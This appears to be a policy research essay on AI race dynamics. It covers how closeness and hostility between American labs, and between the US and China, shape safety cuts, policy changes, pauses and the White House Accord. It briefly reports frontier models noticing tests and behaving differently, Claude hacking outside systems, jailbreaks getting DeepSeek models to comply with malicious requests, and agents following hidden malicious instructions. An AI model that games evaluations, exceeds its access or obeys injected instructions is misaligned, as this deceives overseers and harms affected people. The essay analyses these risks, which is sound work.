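If an American rival has an enmity of 0.1 and is 1.5 months behind the leader, and a Chinese rival has an enmity of 0.8 and is six months behind, the Chinese rival sets the limit because it is eight times as hostile but only four times as far behind. If both rivals think the leader's AI is only 80% as likely to work as it really is, the American rival's effective enmity rises to 0.28 and the Chinese rival's to 0.84. The Chinese rival is then only three times as hostile, so the American rival sets the limit instead. If *T* is ten months, the leader's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.54.

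Distrust increases hostility more between American companies than between the United States and China, because the companies were less hostile to begin with. If each company believes it is the only responsible developer, they may act almost like enemies even if they don't mind losing money or fame. A company might therefore reduce the pressure on itself by letting competitors check its safety work, as long as they didn't also learn how to catch up.

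### What the calculation leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, but it may exist between states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. It warns that officials in an AI race might similarly accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". Accepting a 10% risk would imply an enmity of only 0.1, but someone who took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1. If China had an enmity of 1.2 and a lag of six months, China could set the limit until the American rival's enmity reached 0.3.

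The calculation also depends on both rivals wanting the same prize and being willing to gamble for it. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing to superintelligence, it sets no limit in that race. Lawfare questions whether there is a prize at all, since military AI development has no end point and rivals soon copy what the leader learns. If a company that finishes second can keep competing, both rivals have less reason to take desperate risks.

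Chance matters too, because a Chinese developer might make a breakthrough or steal one. The lags also reflect only the past. If China's shortage of chips makes catching up take longer, China is less of a threat to the leader than it would seem from these lags.

The leader must also judge how hostile its rivals are. An American executive may have worked with the head of a competing company for years, but may know the Chinese government mainly from the news. The executive could easily overestimate China's hostility and cut safety too much, or underestimate it and cut safety too little.

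Finally, the model doesn't include armies or governments. The US government could require all American companies to do the same safety tests, which would reduce the danger from the domestic race, but it could not impose those tests on China. States can also attack each other's AI projects, which creates dangers that have little to do with skipped tests.

### Three dangers that depend differently on the gap

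A developer loses control of an AI system if the system pursues goals that nobody intended and people can't stop it. Hurried testing makes this more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so even thorough tests may miss a problem. The race between American companies probably adds more to this danger at present, unless China is several times as hostile.

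Rendall and colleagues expect the race with China to make developers more secretive and joint research on safety harder. A desperate Chinese company might also gamble, as competitors who are behind do in some of the race models.

War and sabotage are mainly dangers of the race between states. American companies might spy on each other, but they have no armies and can settle their disputes in court. Rendall and colleagues list several ways that AI could lead to war between the United States and China. Military commanders might hand decisions to AI to save time in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still could.

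Ferguson thinks Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, would be China's most obvious target. Instead of invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan, leaving the United States to decide whether to resist by force.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, and they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage.

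The 12-to-24-month American lead that Anthropic wants would therefore give the United States more time for tests, but it would also give China more reason to fear a decisive American advantage. Ferguson compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and suggests that China may be considering whether to act first. Aschenbrenner hopes that China would accept a deal once it knew it had lost. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before then.

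Powerful AI could also let a small group take and keep control of a country, because the group would no longer need soldiers, officials or workers to cooperate. Aschenbrenner fears that the Chinese Communist Party would do this. Rendall and colleagues answer that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American leader become a dictator too, while Liu fears the companies themselves.

A close race offers some protection against concentrated power, since no developer can easily dominate others that have equally good AI. Two American companies a few weeks apart limit each other's power, at least until one of them turns its short lead into a long one. They would do much less to check their own government, which could take control of both. A government also already commands an army and a police force, while a company would have to defeat its government or win it over. The race between the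 United States and China therefore probably creates the greater risk of concentrated power, especially if one country gets far ahead.

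## What developers have cut, and which rival they named

Race models predict that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close or hostile. There is little direct evidence on whether people behave this way. One experiment put volunteers in a simplified AI race, and the rest of the evidence comes from what AI companies have done and how they explained it.

### An experiment with paired volunteers

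In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and had each run an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points.

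A player who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. When the maximum was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. As in the Armstrong model, the risk applied only to players who won or tied.

Before they collected any data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with a taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. Players did take more risks when the maximum was only 10%, but the researchers added that version later. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which the paper's regressions and discussion contradict.)

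The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were about 2.3 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers ignored how players had started the game. In their simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

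The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it doesn't show whether a close race is more dangerous than a loose one. Every pair played under the same rules, and no comparison group had a distant rival or played alone. Any gap between two players came from their own earlier choices, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

If developers copy each other as these players did, a company would probably relax its precautions when a rival does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written something like this into their safety policies.

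### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

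OpenAI did not say which developer it had in mind, and it could have meant an American or a Chinese rival. Google had taken the record on the ECI two weeks earlier, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation.

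Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. The first version of its safety policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to provide some protections whatever other companies do. It recommends the more ambitious ones for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

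Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore withdrew a promise because it expected the promise to become too great a burden later, and did not say that a particular rival had forced it to drop a particular test. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

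In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay if it is about to build a "highly capable" model, one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will. It would wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

The closest competitor from any country can therefore release Anthropic from this promise. With OpenAI only days behind in mid-November 2026, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no one else would soon have such a model, and being several months ahead of China wouldn't help. A single rival similarly limits how careful the leader can be in the Armstrong model, but unlike that model, Anthropic's rule doesn't depend on how hostile the rival is.

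If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risks, it also promises to at least match their precautions and to delay if necessary. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors, American or Chinese, is careless. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

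The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, its board and the trust that oversees it must both approve, and it must publish a comparison with its competitors. Outsiders can therefore check more of Anthropic's reasoning than before, although the company has promised less.

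Critics thought this was a poor exchange. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers whether Anthropic broke its promises. He also describes the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes and thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made them. The company has since revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors in the 8 July version.

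On the day of the change, Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably stronger than anything its rivals had released. A commitment to pause is most likely to matter when a company has just built something much more capable. The timing doesn't show that Mythos Preview caused the change, since Anthropic must have been drafting the policy for some time.

### Testing time and late reports

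Companies publish changes to their policies, but shorter testing more often comes to light through leaks. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, including less than a week for o3 in some cases. Testers had six months with GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competition and named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly after these reports.

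This is the clearest case of a developer reducing its safety work while an American rival was close. Google had just overtaken OpenAI on the ECI. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December, so it could have done some testing of earlier versions in the four months before the release. OpenAI also relied more on automated tests, which can do in hours what used to take people weeks. A few days of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a few days would have in 2023, though probably not as much as six months did.

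Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until mid-April, and TechCrunch quoted experts who said the report had too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google said the first release had been experimental and did not mention a rival. A late report doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests, but nobody outside the company could check while people were already using the model.

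xAI has probably the weakest record of the leading American companies. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety policy and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Both documents appeared in late August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release in public, which is unusual among competitors. xAI, which was trying to catch up with the leaders, didn't give a rival as the reason either.

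These companies' positions in the race do not explain much. Google was late with its report after taking the lead, OpenAI shortened its testing just after losing it, and xAI had never led. All three were within three months of the best American model, but so were companies that published their reports on time. Leaders' views on safety may matter as much as how close their rivals are.

### The case against Anthropic

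Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, has drawn the fiercest recent criticism. On 18 November 2026, a day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say it uses its safety image to attract investors and employees, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges.

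The signatories are an unusual mix. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have ties to competitors, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

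The signatories' evidence about safety work is mostly the February policy change. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. It is unfair to say that Anthropic changed its policy "quietly", since it published the new policy along with its reasons. The charge about investors is harder to answer, because a company that tells investors it will benefit from self-improving AI will find it more difficult to stop building it.

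The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the company's attempt to build such AI reckless, but the statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing to build it too. The signatories single out Anthropic for the contrast between its image and its conduct, so the statement is not evidence that Anthropic is less careful than OpenAI or xAI.

Dario Amodei had already answered many of the same points in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine complaints. They include the February policy, a second, weaker safety document that has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for Claude's hacking of outside systems. Anthropic later withdrew that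 explanation.

Amodei defended both safety documents as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the letter and a draft AI bill it had shared with Congress. He said the company's huge purchases of computing power and its use of Claude to speed up research were ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace. That answer doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have changed course afterwards.

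In late November, after the statement, Amodei repeated his defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a company at the frontier can persuade others to adopt better practices, partly because talented people choose employers with good reputations. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the essay's opening, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

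### When companies talk about China

The safety policies don't name rivals. Companies mention China much more often when they ask governments for something. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from a patchwork of state laws and warned that DeepSeek's progress showed how narrow the American lead was. A month later, OpenAI's safety framework referred only to "another frontier AI developer".

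Naming a Chinese company in a letter to the White House carries little risk and may help the argument, but an executive who named Google in a safety policy would annoy a competitor and might have to prove the accusation. So the difference doesn't show that OpenAI fears Google more than DeepSeek.

Amodei cites China as a reason to limit how far the United States slows down, rather than to reject rules altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, but also that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He thinks companies in democratic countries could slow down together without losing the American lead. In the second essay, he again calls a complete pause undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

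Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei hasn't shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

A company's willingness to give up revenue to slow China down is one sign that it means what it says about China. Anthropic has supported export controls and loses revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls. If so, OpenAI's warnings about China may have had more to do with regulation at home than with China. Anthropic has its own commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back competitors that sell similar models for much less.

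Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed as well. Amodei says the company supported a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed. But Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden important parts of state law, and Calvin thinks it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. After the White House reached an AI accord with the leading companies, someone at Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", which is as much a reason to race OpenAI as to race China.

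### Safety work at Chinese companies

Independent tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported results for several DeepSeek models. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An agent built on that DeepSeek model was about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in its task.

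CAISI has a political interest in such findings, and these models are now more than a year old. But the difference is so large that biased test design is unlikely to explain all of it. Safeguards of this kind also matter less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the safeguards away. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has less reason to spend months perfecting its safeguards.

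The Future of Life Institute's grades from December 2025 suggest that nationality only partly explains differences in AI companies' safety practices. Its reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grades in the C range. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got grades in the D range, but so did the American companies xAI and Meta. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly.

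Chinese companies also have to do some safety work that American ones don't. Chinese rules require them to assess a public chatbot's security and register it with the authorities, who are mainly concerned with political and other forbidden content. A company in a hurry can skip tests for biological weapons or loss of control much more easily than these steps.

Weak safeguards aren't necessarily evidence of corner-cutting. A young company that has never tested its models for biological weapons risks hasn't dropped a safeguard it once had. It may lack the staff to run the tests, or think its models are too weak to be dangerous. The second reason is becoming less convincing. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

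### Cases of restraint

Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models off general release until June 2026, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a company will give up some of its lead for safety even with a close American rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, while Anthropic was still waiting. But Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos Preview throughout, so the delay hurt the company's sales and publicity more than its research. The case also fits the Armstrong model, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can take more safety precautions. A delay by a company that knew it was level or behind would be stronger evidence.

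The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot, a follower in the race, had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of its improvement. Changing the training data was a sensible choice for a company about to publish the weights, because users can't undo it as easily as they can switch off a filter. The decision shows that followers don't always gamble. But at 81%, the model is still a capable hacking tool, and it is publicly available.

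The most recent case involves the two closest rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 December 2026, they said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the methods that keep data secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Because both companies restricted access, neither lost much ground to the other.

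That statement included no pause in research, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one. The two companies were therefore protecting dangerous results rather than slowing down. The case also shows that government pressure can be hard to separate from voluntary restraint.

Anthropic took another unilateral step in September, when it promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei says they have since started work. The arrangement could slow research a little, but it mainly shows outsiders, and perhaps rivals, whether the company keeps its word.

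### The cases by race

The table groups the main cases by the rival that the company, or in one case the press, gave as the reason.

| Race | Date | Developer | What it did | Rival or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | April 2025 | OpenAI | Shortened testing, according to press reports | Google, Meta and xAI, according to people familiar with the matter |
| American companies | February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Held back Mythos-class models | None; it says the delay cost part of its lead |
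| American companies | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses | None; risk of new attacks |
| Either race | April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards | Any frontier developer with weaker safeguards |
| Either race | February 2026 | Anthropic | Ended its unilateral commitment to pause | Other developers, unnamed |
| United States and China | March 2025 | OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws | DeepSeek |
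| United States and China | October 2026 | Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from training | None; risk of misuse |
| Unclear | March–April 2025 | Google | Published a safety report late | None; called the release experimental |
| Unclear | July–August 2025 | xAI | Published a safety report late | None |

No developer in these cases named a Chinese company as its reason for dropping a test or a safeguard. Anonymous sources named American rivals in connection with one cut, and nobody named a rival for the others. This modestly supports the view that competition between American companies has so far reduced safety work more than competition with China has. The two policy changes could be evidence for either race, because one reckless developer anywhere would be enough to trigger them.

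### Other explanations

Some of these changes might have happened without any rival, because testing is expensive and companies learn which tests are worth repeating. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic began to allow six months instead of three between its comprehensive assessments, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to focus on testing often. Fewer and better assessments could well have been safer, even though the change looks like a cut if you count tests or days.

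Customers can also reward some kinds of safety and punish others, even when no competitor is close to the frontier. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and according to Constantin, rivals sometimes use this to win customers from Anthropic. But a bank or a hospital may pay more for a model it trusts.

Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and the buyers will expect growth. Anthropic also warned them in its filing that its views on AI safety could bring political backlash or harsh treatment by regulators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

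Companies can have other motives for restraint. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning at the time and that a slowdown binding everyone would help it stay ahead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever more capable models may be a poor sales pitch. Such motives don't make the extra safety work less real, but a company might drop that work once it no longer helped its business.

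The law may explain some of the weaker promises. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. Google and xAI could no longer legally publish their reports late there, as they did in 2025. But a company that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now sets out its legal obligations in the weaker document that Calvin complained about, separate from its voluntary policy. When it wrote that document, Anthropic may have been more worried about legal enforcement than about competition from OpenAI or China.

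## What slowing one race does to the other

If a common rule slowed every American company equally, none of them would lose ground to another. Chinese companies wouldn't have to follow the rule, so the American lead over China would shrink while the rule lasted. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how long the lead is and what the companies do with the extra time.

### The lead as a budget

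We can measure the national lead in months. If American companies stop advancing for a month while Chinese companies keep their usual pace, the lead shrinks by a month. If the Americans slow to half speed, it shrinks by half a month every month, so a year at half speed reduces the lead as much as a six-month halt.

| Lead at the start | After a 2-month delay | After a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
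| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | 4 months ahead | Level |
| 9 months | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

In December 2026, the American lead in general ability was probably between four and eight months. With a lead in that range, the United States would still be ahead after a two-month delay. After a six-month delay, it could be anywhere from two months behind to two months ahead.

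An American company that slows down alone can do so only until its closest American rival catches up. American companies can use most of the country's lead over China to slow down only if they do it together.

The national budget may be larger than the lead. A follower that learns from the leader has less to learn once the leader stops, as the economist Li Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt, and let *u* be its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If its own research continues at a steady speed, it will catch up after:

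catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If half of the follower's progress came from copying, *u* is 1. If four-fifths did, *u* is 4.

| Lead | Catch-up time, no copying | Half from copying | Four-fifths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

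If the United States led by three months and halted for six, it would end up three months behind a rival that copied nothing. A rival that had relied heavily on copying would only draw level.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies depend on copying. Gan assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, and calculates that copying would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the true share is lower, the budget is closer to the lead itself.

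### Three companies that share one danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the race between American companies. In its main scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period.

Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses a fixed share for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable models and faster progress are both more dangerous, but safety research steadily reduces both dangers. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

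If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. A year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three were level.

A company has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. It will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard, which is the sum of all the monthly risks, by at least:

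*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the 0.075 from the prize contest, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies could lose. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% and a prize share of one-half, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile to a racing company only if it removes at least about 8.3 percentage points of hazard. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because no company can gain on another and they jointly count all of the danger.

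| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

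The companies can still finish with such a tiny research share because their computing power doubles every six months. The comparison between two and three companies covers only their incentives, because Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of companies.

A company that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three lowers its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

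These results describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value 0.075 so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. A common rule still helps when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, but it lowers that chance by 21 points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points.

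The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A 69-month takeoff period is 51 months longer than the race, and that difference far exceeds any published estimate of the American lead over China. Even the capped delay of 12 months would erase a nine-month lead, unless China depended heavily on copying.

In another result, if every American company published all of its findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But this could hurt the United States in its race against China, which could read the findings too.

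### Adding a rival country

Gan's paper on agreements adds a second country that is six months behind, races at full speed and builds safety knowledge half as fast. If the leading country adopted the 0.06% rule, the follower would overtake it after 13.6 months. Other policies would keep the leader ahead, with very different results.

The table gives two figures for each policy. The first assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect against the other's. The second assumes that the danger continues until both have finished.

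| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe, danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Makes researchers use older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Sets a common research share of 0.85% | 72% | 72% |
| Sets a common research share of 2.5% | 57% | 83% |
| Raises safety research to 25%, at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
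| Sets research at 5% and safety at 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

A monthly risk cap and a requirement to use older models in research make things worse in the first column. If the leader had no foreign rival, these rules would reduce the danger from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when both countries have their most dangerous AI.

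The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. In the domestic race, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. A pause at the start lets companies build up safety knowledge before then, while the follower is still well behind.

More safety research doesn't have to reduce the US lead over China. If American companies divert computing power to it from serving customers instead of from capability research, they advance as fast as before. They lose revenue, though, so each would have a reason to refuse unless its competitors had to do the same.

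Most details of a domestic rule matter less than whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower also did as much safety research as the leader normally does, the risk after the pause would be 62%. Helping Chinese companies with safety might then do more good than another month of American delay.

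### Whether domestic rules hand China the lead

The usual objection to domestic rules is that American companies would obey them while Chinese companies raced ahead. This is a reasonable concern when the delay is long. If a rule made two years of progress take American companies four years, they would lose even a nine-month lead, and Chinese companies might take fewer precautions once they were in front.

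But the lead doesn't make anyone safer if the companies never use it for safety. In Gan's full-speed race, the follower would always need at least 9.9 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader could pause for several months and stay ahead. It wins without pausing, and the chance of catastrophe is still 80%.

The United States has reasons not to use up its whole lead on a delay. A lead can also give a country military or bargaining power, and it can protect against a sudden Chinese breakthrough or the theft of a model. The United States also doesn't know exactly how long its lead is. If officials planned a six-month delay because they thought the lead was nine months, but it was actually four, China would be two months ahead at the end.

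A leader that falls behind during a pause might not stay behind. Gan calculates that if the leader stayed paused for 36 months while the follower secretly raced, the follower would pass the point where the leader stopped. The leader would still finish first, 3.6 months after restarting, because its research is much faster. This depends on the leader keeping a large advantage in computing power. Finishing first also wouldn't help if the follower could do serious harm while it was ahead.

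The objection is therefore a good reason to limit how long a domestic slowdown lasts, but not to reject every common rule. A delay of a month or two would use up little of a six-month lead. Lawmakers could also let a rule expire early if independent tests showed China catching up faster than expected.

### The White House Accord

The main American attempt at a common standard so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord's name sounds more ambitious than it is.

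The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement has no penalties, does not require the companies to publish audit results and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

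*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the text "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves room for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

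In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the domestic race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety research, but the companies might respond by racing harder. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

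The accord sets no speed limit, so it reduces the lead over China little or not at all. It also doesn't bind Chinese companies, so its direct effect on the race with China is small. The signers currently police themselves. Congress could make the audits compulsory and let a regulator punish violations, but companies would still choose their own pace unless the law limited that too.

The companies may also need legal protection before they can agree to slow down. Gan notes that even their meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Antitrust officials would probably scrutinize an agreement to delay new products more closely. A government limit on the pace of development would avoid some of these legal problems and would also bind companies that hadn't agreed to slow down.

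### One national project

A more drastic way to end the domestic race would be to merge the leading companies' AI projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea for the United States and its allies. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, although Forethought is very unsure.

The case for merging the American companies' AI projects is that a single project would have no Western competitor to beat. It would also have all of the companies' computing power, which could speed up its early work and lengthen the lead over China, giving the United States more time to slow down or pause later at a dangerous point.

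Gan's model suggests a similar benefit. One owner would bear all of the companies' losses from a catastrophe and couldn't win customers from itself, so its incentives would resemble those under a common rule. But this assumes that the owner wants to protect the combined business, and a government that created the project to beat China might keep racing.

Forethought doubts that merging the American companies into one project would slow the domestic race as much as it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation might reduce racing between separate companies, and those companies sometimes compete to be safer. They can examine each other's systems, publish safety research to improve their reputations and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A merged project would have less reason to do any of this.

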